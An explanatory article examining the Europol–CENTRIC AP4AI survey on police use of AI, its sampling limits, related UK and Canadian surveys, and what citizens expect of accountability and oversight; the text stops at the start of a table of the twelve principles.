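# The AP4AI survey of citizens on accountable police use of AI

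## The project behind the survey and the people it asked

The AP4AI survey asked several thousand people in 30 countries what they thought about police use of artificial intelligence and how police should be held accountable for it. Europol, the European Union's law enforcement agency, ran the survey with CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University in England. In its best-known result, 87% of respondents supported using AI to protect children and vulnerable groups and to investigate criminals and criminal organisations, Infosecurity Magazine reported when Europol announced the project's findings.

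The survey was part of Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AP4AI), a project that began in 2021 and produced twelve principles for police, security and justice agencies that use AI. The project cites the citizens' answers as one of the grounds for those principles, so it matters who the citizens were and how the project found them.

### The partners and their reasons

CENTRIC stands for the Centre of Excellence in Terrorism, Resilience, Intelligence and Organised Crime Research. Babak Akhgar directs it, and his colleague Petra Saskia Bayerl has presented much of its work on AI and the police. Europol's part of the work was done by its Innovation Lab, which EU justice and home affairs ministers told the agency to create in 2019. Europol's *Assessing technology in law enforcement* (2025) describes the Lab's job as finding and developing new tools for investigators, so that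 national forces do not each build the same thing.

CENTRIC and Europol worked on AP4AI as one of the pilot projects of a wider network, the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security. Home affairs ministers endorsed the Hub in December 2019, and a Council committee on security cooperation set it up two months later. Its members include EU agencies, the European Commission, the Council's secretariat and the office of the EU Counter Terrorism Coordinator, according to the Hub's *Mapping of common innovation picture in the EU and EU Member States* (2022).

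Sheffield Hallam University's project page lists four EU agencies as supporters: Eurojust, which helps prosecutors work across borders; CEPOL, which trains police; EUAA, the asylum agency; and FRA, the Fundamental Rights Agency. Infosecurity Magazine describes FRA's role slightly differently from the others', as "advice and contributions". FRA is the only partner whose main work is fundamental rights.

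The project's timing was partly due to legislation. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In the same month, according to Eurojust's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency contributed to a Hub project on accountability principles. The draft Act classed several police uses of AI as "high-risk", including estimating whether a person will offend, detecting emotions or lies, weighing the reliability of evidence, and profiling, according to slides from the European Commission's *CERIS Workshop on Artificial Intelligence in Security Research* (2023). Police could still use such systems, but only with documentation, human oversight and a formal check against the law's requirements. Forces would need a way to examine their own tools, and Eurojust said the project aimed to produce a toolkit that practitioners could use to do so.

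The partners also wanted police to use more AI. In its announcement of the project, Sheffield Hallam University cited crime moving online, volumes of data too large for any team of people to read, and AI's potential against large-scale fraud and child abuse images. Akhgar, Bayerl and colleagues (2022), in *AP4AI*, described the problem as how to seize these opportunities while "safeguarding and demonstrating true accountability" towards society. Europol had a direct stake in the answer. It says in Police Chief Magazine's *Policing in an AI-Driven World* that it uses AI models to tag millions of seized pictures and to extract names, phone numbers and bank accounts from text.

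The organisations that asked the questions hoped the public would accept police use of AI. None of this discredits the survey, but readers who know it will want to see the method.

### What the project means by accountability

CENTRIC sums up accountability as justification, monitoring and enforcement. Police must give reasons for what they do with AI, and someone else must be able to check what they did and impose consequences if the reasons are inadequate. In *From Lab to Law*, Bayerl takes the purpose of accountability from the political scientist Andreas Schedler, who wrote in 1999 of "preventing and redressing abuses of power". She ties accountability to obligations that someone can enforce, which distinguishes it from a code of ethics that a force adopts and oversees itself. The same three elements appear in Responsible AI UK's *AI Accountability in Policing and Security* (2025), which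 describes AIPAS, a later CENTRIC project that extends AP4AI's work to British forces.

Three related ideas are easy to confuse with accountability, and an example helps to tell them apart. Suppose police run a picture from a shop's camera through face-matching software. The software lists one man's photograph first, and officers arrest him for a theft he did not commit.

The project's slides for the Commission's workshop defined legality as the use of AI entirely in line with the law. Here the force had a legal power to run the search. Transparency means the people who judge the police can easily get all the information they need, such as the software's error rate and the record of this search. Explainability means the force can explain its systems and decisions to the public and oversight bodies, including why the software ranked this man first.

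A police force could satisfy all of these and still not be accountable to the man. For that, someone outside the force must be able to demand a justification for an arrest based on a software match, find out how often such arrests happen, and make the force clear his record, compensate him or stop using the tool.

The project counts each of the other three ideas among its twelve principles rather than setting accountability against them. Fraser Sampson, a former UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner who now works at CENTRIC, distinguishes accountability from legality in much the same way. In *UK citizens say the police should be using AI*, he writes that police answer to the courts for their use of AI, but that accountability has "more to it than keeping within the law". Biometric Update's *AI is coming to policing* is blunter about explanation, saying that a force that has bought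 technology it cannot explain will gain little by pleading that the technology is a black box.

The formula leaves open who should receive the justification. Bayerl, in *AI Accountability in Policing and Security (AIPAS)*, calls "accountable for what and to whom" the tricky part. Police officers told her team that they answer to the public, and she adds that the public "is not a uniform entity". That is a good reason to run a survey and to look closely at which part of the public it reaches.

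### Three sources of evidence

AP4AI drew on a review of how agencies already handled accountability, a consultation of experts, and the survey. The experts came from 28 countries. Infosecurity Magazine lists them as law enforcement officials, lawyers and prosecutors, data protection and fundamental rights experts, and people from industry and technical fields. The survey covered members of the public in 30 countries. Accounts of the project often give the two country counts close together, but they refer to different groups.

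A review of practice can find rules that already work somewhere, and a prosecutor or a data protection lawyer can judge whether a proposed duty would work in a real investigation. Of the project's sources, only the survey could show what people with no professional stake expect of the police, and most people misidentified by police AI will belong to this group.

CENTRIC has run other studies of citizens and police AI, and their findings are sometimes reported together with AP4AI's. Ezzeddine, Bayerl and Gibson (2023) cite the AP4AI framework in the introduction to *Citizen Perspectives on Necessary Safeguards to the Use of AI*, but their evidence is 111 interviews from eight countries, which they gathered for a separate EU project called AIDA. Those interviewees are not part of the AP4AI sample, and neither are the 10,114 people in the United Kingdom who answered CENTRIC's later survey, from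 2025.

### Thirty countries and two totals

The 30 countries were the 27 members of the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia, according to Sheffield Hallam University's *Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AP4AI)*, a case study on the British government's website. Twenty-eight of the 30 are European, a natural choice for a project within an EU network. The survey reached nobody in Africa, Asia or Latin America, and within Europe it left out Norway, Switzerland and the western Balkans. Akhgar and colleagues claim that the principles are "universal and jurisdiction-neutral" and can guide practitioners globally, but this survey does not support that claim for countries such as Brazil or India.

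Sources differ on the total number of respondents. Infosecurity Magazine reported "more than 5500". Sheffield Hallam's announcement gives "over 6,000", its case study gives "6,000+", and the report of the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security (2022) on its annual event gives 6,000. None of them explains the difference, but it hardly matters for most purposes, since 500 more or fewer answers would barely change the precision of a result for the whole sample.

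The first results appeared in the Framework Blueprint, a 2022 project report by Akhgar, Bayerl and seven co-authors, so the first respondents must have answered between the project's start in 2021 and that publication. The report on the Hub's September 2022 event already gives the full count of 6,000 people, so they very probably all answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Most of them will have been thinking of AI they had read about or seen in films, and few could have used a chatbot at work.

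At least some of the questions offered a graded scale of agreement, since the 87% combines those who agreed with those who agreed strongly. Others let people answer in their own words, and the project's slides for the Commission's workshop include two of these answers.

Those slides, the university's announcement and the Hub's report do not state how the project recruited its respondents, which languages it used, whether it set quotas for age, sex or education, or whether it weighted the answers. This is a serious omission for a survey that helps to justify rules for the police, because whether the 87% figure describes the public or only the people who happened to reply depends on how they were recruited.

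A poll from the same year gives this information in one sentence. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, wanted to know what EU citizens thought of exempting national security from the AI Act. Its *Public opinion polling among EU citizens* (2022) reports that the research firm Focaldata surveyed a nationally representative sample of 500 people in each of 12 member states, 6,105 in all. The total is close to AP4AI's, but readers of the ECNL poll can tell how many people each national figure is based on, and that the pollster tried to make each sample resemble its country's population.

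### How much precision a sample of this size could give

Sampling error is the error that comes from asking some people instead of everyone. For a simple random sample, in which every member of the population has the same chance of selection, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked.

For the lower total of 5,500 people and a result of 87%, the formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13/5,500), or about 0.9 percentage points. If researchers drew such a sample repeatedly, about 95 in every 100 samples would give a result within 0.9 points of the true share. With 6,000 people, the margin still rounds to 0.9.

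Results for single countries are less precise. If the 5,500 people were divided evenly among the 30 countries, each country would have about 183. The margin of error for a country that also stood at 87% would be about 5 points, and two countries would have to differ by roughly 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With ECNL's 500 people per country, the margin would be about 3 points. Even under good conditions, the middle of a ranking of the 30 countries by support for police AI would therefore be mostly noise.

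Both assumptions are only illustrative, since no published account describes the AP4AI sample as random or as evenly split across countries. With an even split and no weighting, Malta would count for as much in the overall figure as Germany, which has well over a hundred times as many people.

The formula also covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for a skewed sample, and a larger sample recruited the same way would be just as skewed. *Strategies to Counter Artificial Intelligence in Law Enforcement* (2024) gives an idea of how skewed a sample can be. The researchers behind this smaller survey in Greece, Italy and Spain invited people through their own organisations' websites and social media channels. Of the 256 participants, about three quarters held a university degree, 6% were 55 or older and 3% described themselves as members of an ethnic minority. The paper reports all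 this openly.

An invented example shows how such a lean can distort a result. Suppose a third of the population are graduates, and 90% of graduates and 75% of everyone else approve of some police use of AI, so overall approval is 80%. A sample in which three quarters are graduates will show about 86%, whether it contains 250 people or 250,000. That error of 6 points is several times the 0.9 given by the formula, which does not measure this kind of error.

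Researchers can correct this fault if they record education and give each graduate's answer less weight, but they cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. People who distrust the police, for example, may well ignore a questionnaire from a project that a police agency helps to run, and adjusting for age or education will not make up for their missing answers.

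## Public support for police AI, and how it differs from trust

The 87% figure that Infosecurity Magazine reported covers police use of AI both to protect children and vulnerable groups and to investigate criminals. A person could favour one use more than the other, so it matters whether the project asked about both in a single question or combined the answers to several.

*Safety, privacy, or both* (Ezzeddine, Bayerl and Gibson, 2023), another paper by CENTRIC researchers, cites AP4AI results in which 90% agreed or strongly agreed with using AI to safeguard children and vulnerable groups, and 79% with using it to prevent crimes before they happen. The project must therefore have asked about at least some uses separately, and the 87% probably combines or summarises several answers. If it is the average for safeguarding and investigating criminals, support for the latter would be about 84%.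 It could also be the share who agreed with both purposes, or a loosely reported figure for the investigation question alone. Neither source prints the questions, explains the 87% or gives results by country.

Approval of police AI was 11 points higher for protecting children than for preventing crime. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11% of them, about 600 people, approved of the first use but not the second. Even among respondents who generally favoured police AI, approval depended on what the police would use it for.

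### Purpose, tool and user

People can approve of a purpose, such as finding abused children, without accepting every tool used for it. They may also accept a tool but not trust the police to use it properly.

Suppose a woman strongly agrees that police should use AI to find abused children. Her local force then proposes live face recognition in a shopping street, where cameras would compare every passer-by with a watch list that includes missing children. She still wants the children found, but she objects because the force would be scanning thousands of people it has no reason to suspect.

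The force drops the cameras and offers to run the software only on images from suspects' computers. She approves of the purpose and now accepts the tool, but she does not trust the police. She remembers that officers once used another database to look up protesters, and she doubts that they will keep to the limit.

She would have counted towards the 87% throughout. The reported wording covers whom the police would protect and whom they would pursue, but it doesn't mention a particular tool, an error rate, limits on use or innocent people whose data the police would collect. Agreeing with it therefore shows approval of a purpose. The statement is also easy to agree with, since few people oppose protecting children, and survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which researchers call acquiescence.

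Some of the project's respondents distrusted the police. Its slides for the European Commission workshop quote one who wrote "I would never trust them" and cited Pegasus, spyware that several governments have used against journalists and politicians. This respondent reasoned that if a state could use Pegasus with impunity against people who were not terrorists, nothing would stop the police from doing the same. In another comment, a respondent imagined an AI system that monitored the police's own use of AI and immediately told the public about abuses. With that in place, the respondent might be "50% confident" that the police would act legally. Neither comment objects to a particular purpose for police AI, and someone could hold either view while strongly agreeing with its use to protect children. The project selected these comments for a slide, so they do not show how many respondents felt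 the same way.

The University of Lincoln's *Public Attitudes Towards the Use of Automatic Face Recognition Technology* (2022), a summary of work with the University of New South Wales, also reports that support depends greatly on both what the technology is for and who operates it. People trusted the police most, then government, then private companies. UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, surveyed 670 people on six continents and found more trust in AI than in the police. The sample is too small and scattered to describe any one country, but the result shows that doubts about police AI need not be doubts about the technology.

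### Five perspectives on safety and privacy

Ezzeddine and colleagues studied how people reason when safety and privacy conflict. Like their interviews on safeguards, this study was part of the AIDA project, not AP4AI. They interviewed 16 people in Germany, 16 in the Netherlands and 11 in the United Kingdom using Q methodology, which groups people by how they rank a set of statements.

Each participant received nine deliberately extreme statements. One was that falsifying personal information online to protect one's privacy is "totally appropriate", even if it makes police AI less accurate. Another was that it is acceptable to destroy face-recognition cameras if they lead to biased over-policing of the neighbourhood. Participants placed the statements on a grid from −2 (strongest disagreement) to +2 (strongest agreement), with one space at each end, two each at −1 and +1, and three in the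 middle. Someone who agreed with five statements therefore had to decide which one mattered most and place it in the top space. The interviewers encouraged participants to explain their choices.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis. In Q methodology, this technique compares whole rankings to find people who sorted the statements alike, whereas in an ordinary survey it finds questions that people tend to answer alike. Each cluster of people becomes a "perspective" with its own typical ranking, which the researchers interpret using the interviews. Five clusters included 42 of the 43 participants.

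| Perspective | People | Strongest agreement | Strongest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy first | 10 | Falsifying one's data online to protect privacy is appropriate | Police AI may monitor me online for safety, but never offline |
| Safety first | 7 | Police AI may monitor me online for safety, but never offline | Destroying cameras that cause over-policing is appropriate |
| Protective AI | 10 | People should stop behaving aggressively in crowds where police use AI | Destroying cameras that cause over-policing is appropriate |
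| Not me | 6 | I have a moral duty to put other people's safety first | Falsifying one's data online to protect privacy is appropriate |
| Anti-surveillance | 9 | Asking family and friends never to post pictures of me is fine | To escape police cameras, I must accept avoiding public spaces |

The "Not me" group wanted AI to keep society safe but preferred that the police not use data about the group's own members. The "Protective AI" group welcomed AI that might calm a crowd but wanted friends and family to keep their pictures off social media. Only the "Anti-surveillance" group leaned towards approving the destruction of cameras. Even so, its members placed the duty to put other people's safety first on the agreeing side of the grid, as did every group except "Privacy first". Someone who strongly objects to surveillance could therefore sincerely agree with a statement about using AI to protect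 children.

Some of the labels are uncertain. The top statement in the "Safety first" ranking accepts online monitoring but rejects offline monitoring, so its high rank does not show which half people agreed with. The paper nevertheless describes this group as not opposing police AI in either setting. The choice of five clusters was also partly a judgement, because one statistical criterion pointed to five and another to three. The researchers kept five because a three-cluster solution would have left out nine participants.

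The head counts in the table don't measure how common each perspective is among the public. Each country's team recruited a group that interested them: mostly young women in Germany, people with cybersecurity expertise in the Netherlands, and people with a migration background in the United Kingdom. Nobody over 60 took part. Five of the ten people in "Privacy first" were from the Dutch group, and none of the seven in "Safety first" were. With numbers this small that may be chance, but a different choice of groups could easily have changed the counts. Q methodology can show that a way of thinking exists and how its parts fit together, but estimating how many people share it would take a much larger sample, recruited to resemble the population.

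### Asking about specific tools

*International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, by the political scientist Andreas Jungherr, reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how appropriate they found six police uses of AI: live face recognition, border surveillance, monitoring of public spaces, automated searches of evidence, identifying suspects by combining data, and crime prediction. These ratings measure acceptance of a tool much more closely than the 87% does, because the woman in the example could rate evidence searches highly and live face recognition poorly.

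The same project's questions on military AI show how much ratings can vary by task even when the user is the same. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports average German ratings of 5.33 out of 7 for AI that examines satellite images for enemy supply routes and 4.15 for a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

Jungherr concludes that the German public is not uniformly sceptical of AI and that many state uses receive "broadly permissive support", although support is lower in Germany than in other countries. He also used a statistical model to test whether trust in the police, trust in legal institutions, fear of crime, and beliefs about AI's benefits and risks predict support for police AI. Belief in AI's benefits was a strong predictor, and trust in institutions and worries about security also helped predict support. These results cannot prove that any of these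 attitudes causes support. But if people back police AI partly because they think well of AI in general, high approval of it is a poor guide to what they think of the police.

CENTRIC's 2025 survey in the United Kingdom measured support and trust separately. CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation* (2025) reports that 61.3% of respondents supported police use of AI, and Sheffield Hallam University reports that 54.9% trusted the police to use it as an aid to decisions.

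### What a national average can hide

*Divergent Perspectives* (Samuels-Wortley, Wortley and Blair, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,014 adults in Canada from May 2025. The researchers recruited extra Black and Indigenous respondents to compare these groups with others. Overall, 47% supported police use of AI, 19% opposed it and 28% took neither side.

Only 29% of Indigenous respondents supported police use of AI, compared with 46% of White, 60% of Black and 62% of South Asian respondents. Overall support was 47%, close to the figure for White respondents because they made up two thirds of the sample. Removing all 164 Indigenous respondents would raise overall support only to 49%, so readers could not infer this group's views from the total.

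| Group | Respondents | Support police use of AI | Confident or very confident that police use AI openly and ethically |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 90 | 62% | 42% |
| Black | 193 | 60% | 34% |
| Asian | 122 | 50% | 26% |
| Other racialised groups | 122 | 50% | 26% |
| White | 1,323 | 46% | 23% |
| Indigenous | 164 | 29% | 19% |
| All | 2,014 | 47% | 25% |

In every group, fewer people were confident in the police than supported the technology. This comparison leaves out the 35% of the whole sample who were "somewhat confident", and counting them would put confidence above support.

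Black respondents were among the most favourable to police AI, yet 51% of them were concerned or very concerned that it might unfairly target minority communities. The same share were concerned or very concerned about police using AI to predict who is likely to commit crimes, compared with 39% of White respondents. Samuels-Wortley and colleagues suggest that Black respondents may hope technology will make policing more consistent, and that Indigenous respondents may be reserved about police AI because of the history of colonial policing. Their survey did not test either explanation.

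The differences between groups are too large to be sampling noise. Even with only 164 Indigenous respondents, the margin of error on their 29% is about 7 points. But the analysis does not adjust for age, gender or place of residence, which may explain some of the gap between racial groups. The questionnaire also described police AI favorably, as "smart computer programs" that may help police prevent and investigate crimes. Because 43% of the public had heard nothing about the subject, this description may have raised support somewhat.

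The answers on individual uses again show how much responses change when a question asks about a tool instead of a purpose. The figures show something closer to a single jump in concern, for predicting which individuals will offend, although the researchers describe concern as rising as the uses become more intrusive. Between 27% and 30% were concerned or very concerned about automated report writing, monitoring public spaces, finding patterns in data and predicting where crime will occur. For predicting which individuals will offend, the share was 41%, or 67% including those who were "somewhat concerned". In the AP4AI survey, 79% had approved of using AI to prevent crimes before they happen. The two surveys covered different countries and used different scales, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but predicting who will offend is one way of preventing crime, and many people who like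 the aim may well dislike the method.

An overall figure of 87% leaves less room for disagreement than Canada's 47%, but it can still hide a small group's views entirely. If a minority made up 5% of the AP4AI sample and none of its members agreed, the total would still reach 87% as long as 92% of everyone else agreed.

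## What citizens expect of accountability, oversight and redress

AP4AI respondents agreed even more widely about accountability than about the uses of police AI. Over 90% said police "should be held accountable for the way they use AI and its consequences", according to Infosecurity Magazine. If the same people also answered the question behind the 87% figure, at least 77% of them wanted police both to use AI and to be held accountable for it.

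The magazine, Sheffield Hallam University's announcement and the university's case study give no figures on who respondents wanted to oversee police AI or what remedies they wanted when it harmed someone. In the case study, the project's own view is that public bodies should let people challenge decisions and seek redress through independent and transparent procedures. The university does not say how many respondents shared this view or whether the survey asked about it.

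### What near-unanimity leaves open

Novelli, a researcher in legal studies at the University of Bologna, treats accountability as a relation in which one party answers to another. Both parties must recognise the authority, the authority must be able to ask questions, and the power of the party that answers must be limited in some way. Someone can agree that police should be accountable for AI without having decided who should question them, what they should be asked, or how their power should be limited.

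Respondents could all agree with the AP4AI statement and still want different kinds of accountability. For example, in the case of the man whom police arrested after face-matching software listed his photograph first, one respondent might want the chief constable to check that officers followed the law, and to apologise if they did not. Another might want a court to decide whether the software's error rate was acceptable and to award compensation. A third might want a regulator to decide whether a shop theft justifies a face search at all, and to switch the software off if it doesn't.

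The statement also combines the way police use AI with the consequences of using it. If the software made an error that no officer could have noticed, some people would blame the force for relying on it and others would blame the supplier. Translation may have added to the ambiguity. French, Spanish and Italian speakers commonly use one word for both accountability and responsibility, although a person can be responsible for a mistake without having to justify it to anyone.

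Two people can both sincerely say that police should be accountable for AI and still disagree about who should set the rules, as a recent British dispute shows. In June 2026 Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, argued that forces should not have to wait for legislation every time they want to use a new technology. Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, replied for the civil liberties group Liberty that forces had spent years introducing AI without governance or oversight, and pointed to a map showing more than 70 tools in England and Wales. But she agreed with Rowley that a new law for each tool would be impractical.

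Some British forces already answer to an elected police and crime commissioner. Slides by Nelson (2026) list what commissioners have done about AI: regular accountability meetings with the chief constable, ethics committees (some for a particular technology), and policy directions. An ethics committee that can only give advice would not meet CENTRIC's definition of accountability, because it cannot enforce anything, though a member of the public might well find it sufficient.

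### What 111 interviewees asked for

In the AIDA interviews, which were separate from AP4AI, researchers asked 111 people an open question about what police should do to protect them from the negative effects of AI. Ezzeddine and colleagues counted 113 recommendations and sorted them into seven groups.

Interviewees made more recommendations about education and law than about privacy. They wanted training for officers, help from outside experts, and school lessons on how police collect data and how much AI contributes to decisions. Technical suggestions included regular evaluations, including of whether the tools affected crime rates. Other people wanted the police to vet the staff who handle AI, leave final decisions to humans, or blur the faces of people not under suspicion. A few wanted police to give up AI and work harder at traditional methods. A few others saw no harm to guard against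 or thought no safeguard could work.

Interviewees mentioned oversight among the legal safeguards. One participant in the Netherlands asked for "well-defined and well-enforced limits" on what police may do with data. Interviewees suggested that an independent agency, an unbiased third party or the government could monitor the police, enforce the law and check that police stored data safely and for no longer than the law allows. A government that funds the police and campaigns on crime has less freedom to criticise them than an agency with its own legal powers.

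None of the seven groups concerns compensation or other remedies for people whom police AI has already harmed. This is probably because the question was about how police could protect people from harm, rather than what police would owe them afterwards.

*Should Everyone Have Access to AI?* (Ezzeddine and Bayerl, 2024) reports that the same interviews also covered whether only the police should have AI tools for security or whether participants wanted access themselves. Most commonly, participants preferred that police and other government agencies own the tools. "They must protect us," one Portuguese participant said. A smaller number opposed police ownership because they doubted the police's expertise or openness. Some compared the tools to guns and thought no private citizen, themselves included, should have them. Others wanted AI to defend themselves against cybercrime, and a few of these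 did not want other people to have it. The remaining participants were unsure or thought nobody should own it.

People can prefer the police as owner and still want someone to oversee the police. Some participants who trusted the police with AI also suggested a role for independent auditors and academics. But the interviewers had asked people to choose between the police and themselves, so the answers are weak evidence about who should oversee the police.

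The interviews took place in eight countries: the Czech Republic, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom. The method section of the ownership paper lists all eight, with numbers that add up to 111, and the safeguards paper also gives eight. The abstract of the ownership paper incorrectly gives seven.

Ezzeddine and Bayerl describe the six Portuguese participants both as familiar with AI and as having limited knowledge of it. They also give the German group's age range as 18 to 25 but its average age as 26.3. Each national team chose whom to interview, including AI experts in Spain and people over 65 in Italy, so the interviews are not evidence of how popular each safeguard is among the public.

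### Who answered the 2025 UK survey

In 2025, CENTRIC put more specific questions to a much larger group of 10,114 people aged 14 and over. *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes the anonymous online survey, which ran from April to June. The survey company Qualtrics recruited participants from panels, which are lists of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. CENTRIC's AIPAS project paid for the survey with public research money.

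CENTRIC mentions neither quotas nor weighting in its public report, so the percentages probably count every respondent equally. The sample does not match the population closely. England supplied 69% of respondents but has about 84% of the UK's people, while Scotland and Northern Ireland each had nearly twice their share of the population and Wales had more than twice its share. Black respondents made up 9.8% of the sample, compared with 4.0% of the population in the 2021 census of England and Wales, and Asian respondents made up 5.2%, compared with 9.3%. People aged 18 to 24 made up 19.0% of the sample, against about 8% in the census, and people 65 or older made up 12.9%, against 18.6%. The published numbers also contain a small error, since the totals for the four nations add up to 10,144.

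The imbalance between nations has little effect on the figure for trust in the police, which ranged only from 56.0% in Wales to 59.3% in Northern Ireland. Weighting each nation by its population would change the UK figure by half a percentage point at most. Age could matter more, because CENTRIC refers to generational differences in trust and its sample has more than twice the census share of people aged 18 to 24. Without results by age, readers cannot tell whether this raised or lowered the overall figures.

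### Support, trust and the demand for accountability

Respondents were more willing to support police use of AI than to trust it, and they were least willing to trust AI that makes decisions on its own.

| Subject of the question | Favourable | Neutral or no effect | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on police capabilities | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |
| Police use of AI | 61.3% | 19.6% | 19.1% |
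| Trust in police to use AI as decision support | 54.9% | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Trust in police to use AI accountably | 53.3% | 21.1% | 25.6% |
| Trust in AI to make its own policing decisions | 36.0% | 24.3% | 39.7% |

The fall of almost 19 points between AI that supports decisions and AI that makes them independently fits many interviewees' view that a human should make the final decision. About 40% of respondents were unwilling to provide personal data to train police AI, and only 9.3% were very willing.

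Citizens were most concerned that police would blame AI when something went wrong. They worried about this more than about their own privacy or about errors that might affect them personally. This concern is directly about accountability, because a police force that can blame the software no longer has to justify its own decision.

CENTRIC then asked whether AI systems should have to go through an accountability process before police deploy them, and whether there is enough accountability now. Bayerl gives the full range of answers.

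| Answer | Should the process be mandatory? | Is there sufficient accountability? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely | 51.3% | 5.7% |
| Considerably | 24.2% | 13.7% |
| Somewhat | 17.6% | 39.0% |
| Barely | 4.6% | 28.8% |
| Not at all | 2.4% | 12.9% |

CENTRIC adds the top two answers to get its headline figures of 75.5% in favour of a mandatory process and under 20% who see sufficient accountability today. The first result is solid, since just over half chose the strongest answer. The second depends more on which answers count as sufficient. Another 39.0% thought accountability was "somewhat" sufficient, so a majority saw at least a moderate amount of it. These answers also measure impressions, since few people can know what checks their local force carries out. A force with good but unpublicised checks would score as badly as one with none.

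Sampson writes that the 61.3% supported police AI provided that it came with strong accountability, oversight and safeguards. CENTRIC reports that figure without the condition, and respondents called for a mandatory process in answer to a separate question. The two groups must overlap, but up to 24.5% of respondents could have supported police AI without being among the 75.5% who wanted a mandatory process. Sampson may be right about most supporters, but only a cross-tabulation of the two questions could show it.

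### Which measures would build trust

Respondents also rated how much trust each of five measures would give them in police use of AI.

| Measure | Considerable or very high trust | Slight or no trust |
|---|---|---|
| Effective accountability | 40.0% | Below 40.0% |
| Close monitoring | 38.5% | Below 38.5% |
| Enforced changes to the AI system after harm | 33.4% | 35.2% |
| Compensation and redress | 33.3% | 35.5% |
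| Explanation and justification | 30.4% | 39.0% |

Even the highest-rated measure would give considerable trust to only two people in five. For the three lowest-rated measures, more people reported little or no trust than reported a lot.

CENTRIC concludes that accountability builds more trust than explainability. The gap of almost ten points is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison favoured accountability. CENTRIC defines accountability as justification, monitoring and enforcement, so respondents were comparing accountability with parts of itself. The word "effective" also favoured it, because people who doubt that monitoring would work can still say they would trust accountability that did. A fairer test would compare "effective accountability" with "a clear and truthful explanation", or drop the word "effective".

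Comparing close monitoring with explanation avoids this problem, and monitoring still leads by about eight points. That makes sense if people doubt the police's honesty, because a monitor can check whether the force's own explanation is true.

The 33.3% for compensation and redress measures how many respondents said it would make them trust the police, not how many want remedies. The wrongly arrested man could believe that the force owes him money and still distrust it after being paid. Compensation repairs some of the harm from a past error, whereas trust concerns what police will do next. CENTRIC still recommends a national framework for redress and compensation, modelled on ombudsman schemes, which let people take complaints about a public body to an outside investigator.

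CENTRIC's public report gives only overall figures for the five measures. Bayerl has argued that publics differ in what they need from accountability, including what they want to know, whom they believe and how far they want to take part. The survey could test this, because 11.2% of respondents, or about 1,130 people, said they belonged to a group that the police discriminate against. That is enough people to show whether this group would rely less than other respondents on an explanation from the police, and more on an outside monitor.

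### Oversight of tools that people accept

The survey also measured demand for oversight in 32 specific scenarios. Each described an AI tool and how the police or another agency would use it. Respondents rated how acceptable the scenario was, how much they trusted the AI, and how much monitoring they expected from an independent body.

In one scenario, a local force uses AI to tell whether an image of child sexual abuse shows a real child or was made with AI, so that officers can concentrate on finding real victims. CENTRIC describes trust in this tool and acceptance of it as considerable, yet 62.1% of respondents wanted independent oversight, one of the highest figures in the survey. There is good reason to want both the tool, which could save officers a great deal of time, and independent oversight. If the tool wrongly labelled a photograph of a real child as artificial, police might stop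 looking for that child, and nobody outside the force would know.

In another scenario, AI answers 999 emergency calls, talks to the caller, and decides whether and when to send officers. Only 27.4% accepted this and 26.3% trusted it, among the lowest ratings for any scenario. CENTRIC also lists it among the uses for which people strongly expected independent oversight. People already want the abuse-image tool, and oversight would be a check on it, but oversight might not be enough for the emergency call system because most respondents did not accept it.

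In Sheffield Hallam University's *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing* (2025), Babak Akhgar says that the public expects "strong independent oversight and accountability". CENTRIC goes further and calls independent monitoring a general expectation whenever police deploy AI. Responses to the scenarios support a slightly weaker claim. Only 45.2% wanted independent oversight of sensors that direct officers to possible trouble at demonstrations, and only 36.7% wanted it for an AI system that buys police uniforms. More people trusted the uniform system (54.5%) than wanted it monitored.

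People seem to want more oversight as the possible harm grows, and CENTRIC advises police to think the same way. Its *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) treats purely administrative AI much like AI in any other public service. Police should expect to account more fully for uses such as covert surveillance, and the risks are greater still when software infers someone's mood or race.

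Whether AI makes the final decision may matter less to respondents than CENTRIC suggests. CENTRIC says they wanted the strongest oversight where AI makes its own decisions in high-risk situations. It cites a tool that reviews evidence and summarises cases, for which 63.7% wanted oversight. But in that scenario, solicitors read the summary and decide whether to charge the suspect. Respondents may have recognised that a human decision offers limited protection when the human sees only what the AI included.

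### Comparing the UK answers with AP4AI's

Support for police AI was 87% in the AP4AI survey and 61.3% in the later UK survey, but these figures do not establish a trend. The AP4AI figure concerned protecting children and catching criminals, while the UK question was about police use of AI in general. The AP4AI survey covered 30 countries and the UK survey covered one, and chatbots became part of ordinary life in the years between them. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

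Over 90% of AP4AI respondents wanted police to answer for their use of AI, and 75.5% in the UK wanted a mandatory process before deployment. The second demand is much more specific. Someone could agree with the first but reject the second because they want courts to punish misuse afterwards and think prior checks would slow urgent investigations.

Comparisons within each survey are safer, because the same people answered in the same year. In both surveys, more people asked for accountability than supported police AI: over 90% against 87% in AP4AI, and 75.5% against 61.3% in the UK. The AP4AI gap is small and may partly reflect how easy both statements were to agree with. The 14-point UK gap is stronger evidence of a real difference, but CENTRIC helped to run both surveys, and no team without a stake in accountability tools has yet repeated either one.

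## How the survey fed into the twelve principles

AP4AI respondents agreed that police should answer for their use of AI, and the project's twelve principles set out what that would involve. The meanings below follow the project's slides for the European Commission's workshop. The last column gives the names CENTRIC used when it adapted the principles for British police in 2025.

| Principle | Meaning | 2025 UK name |
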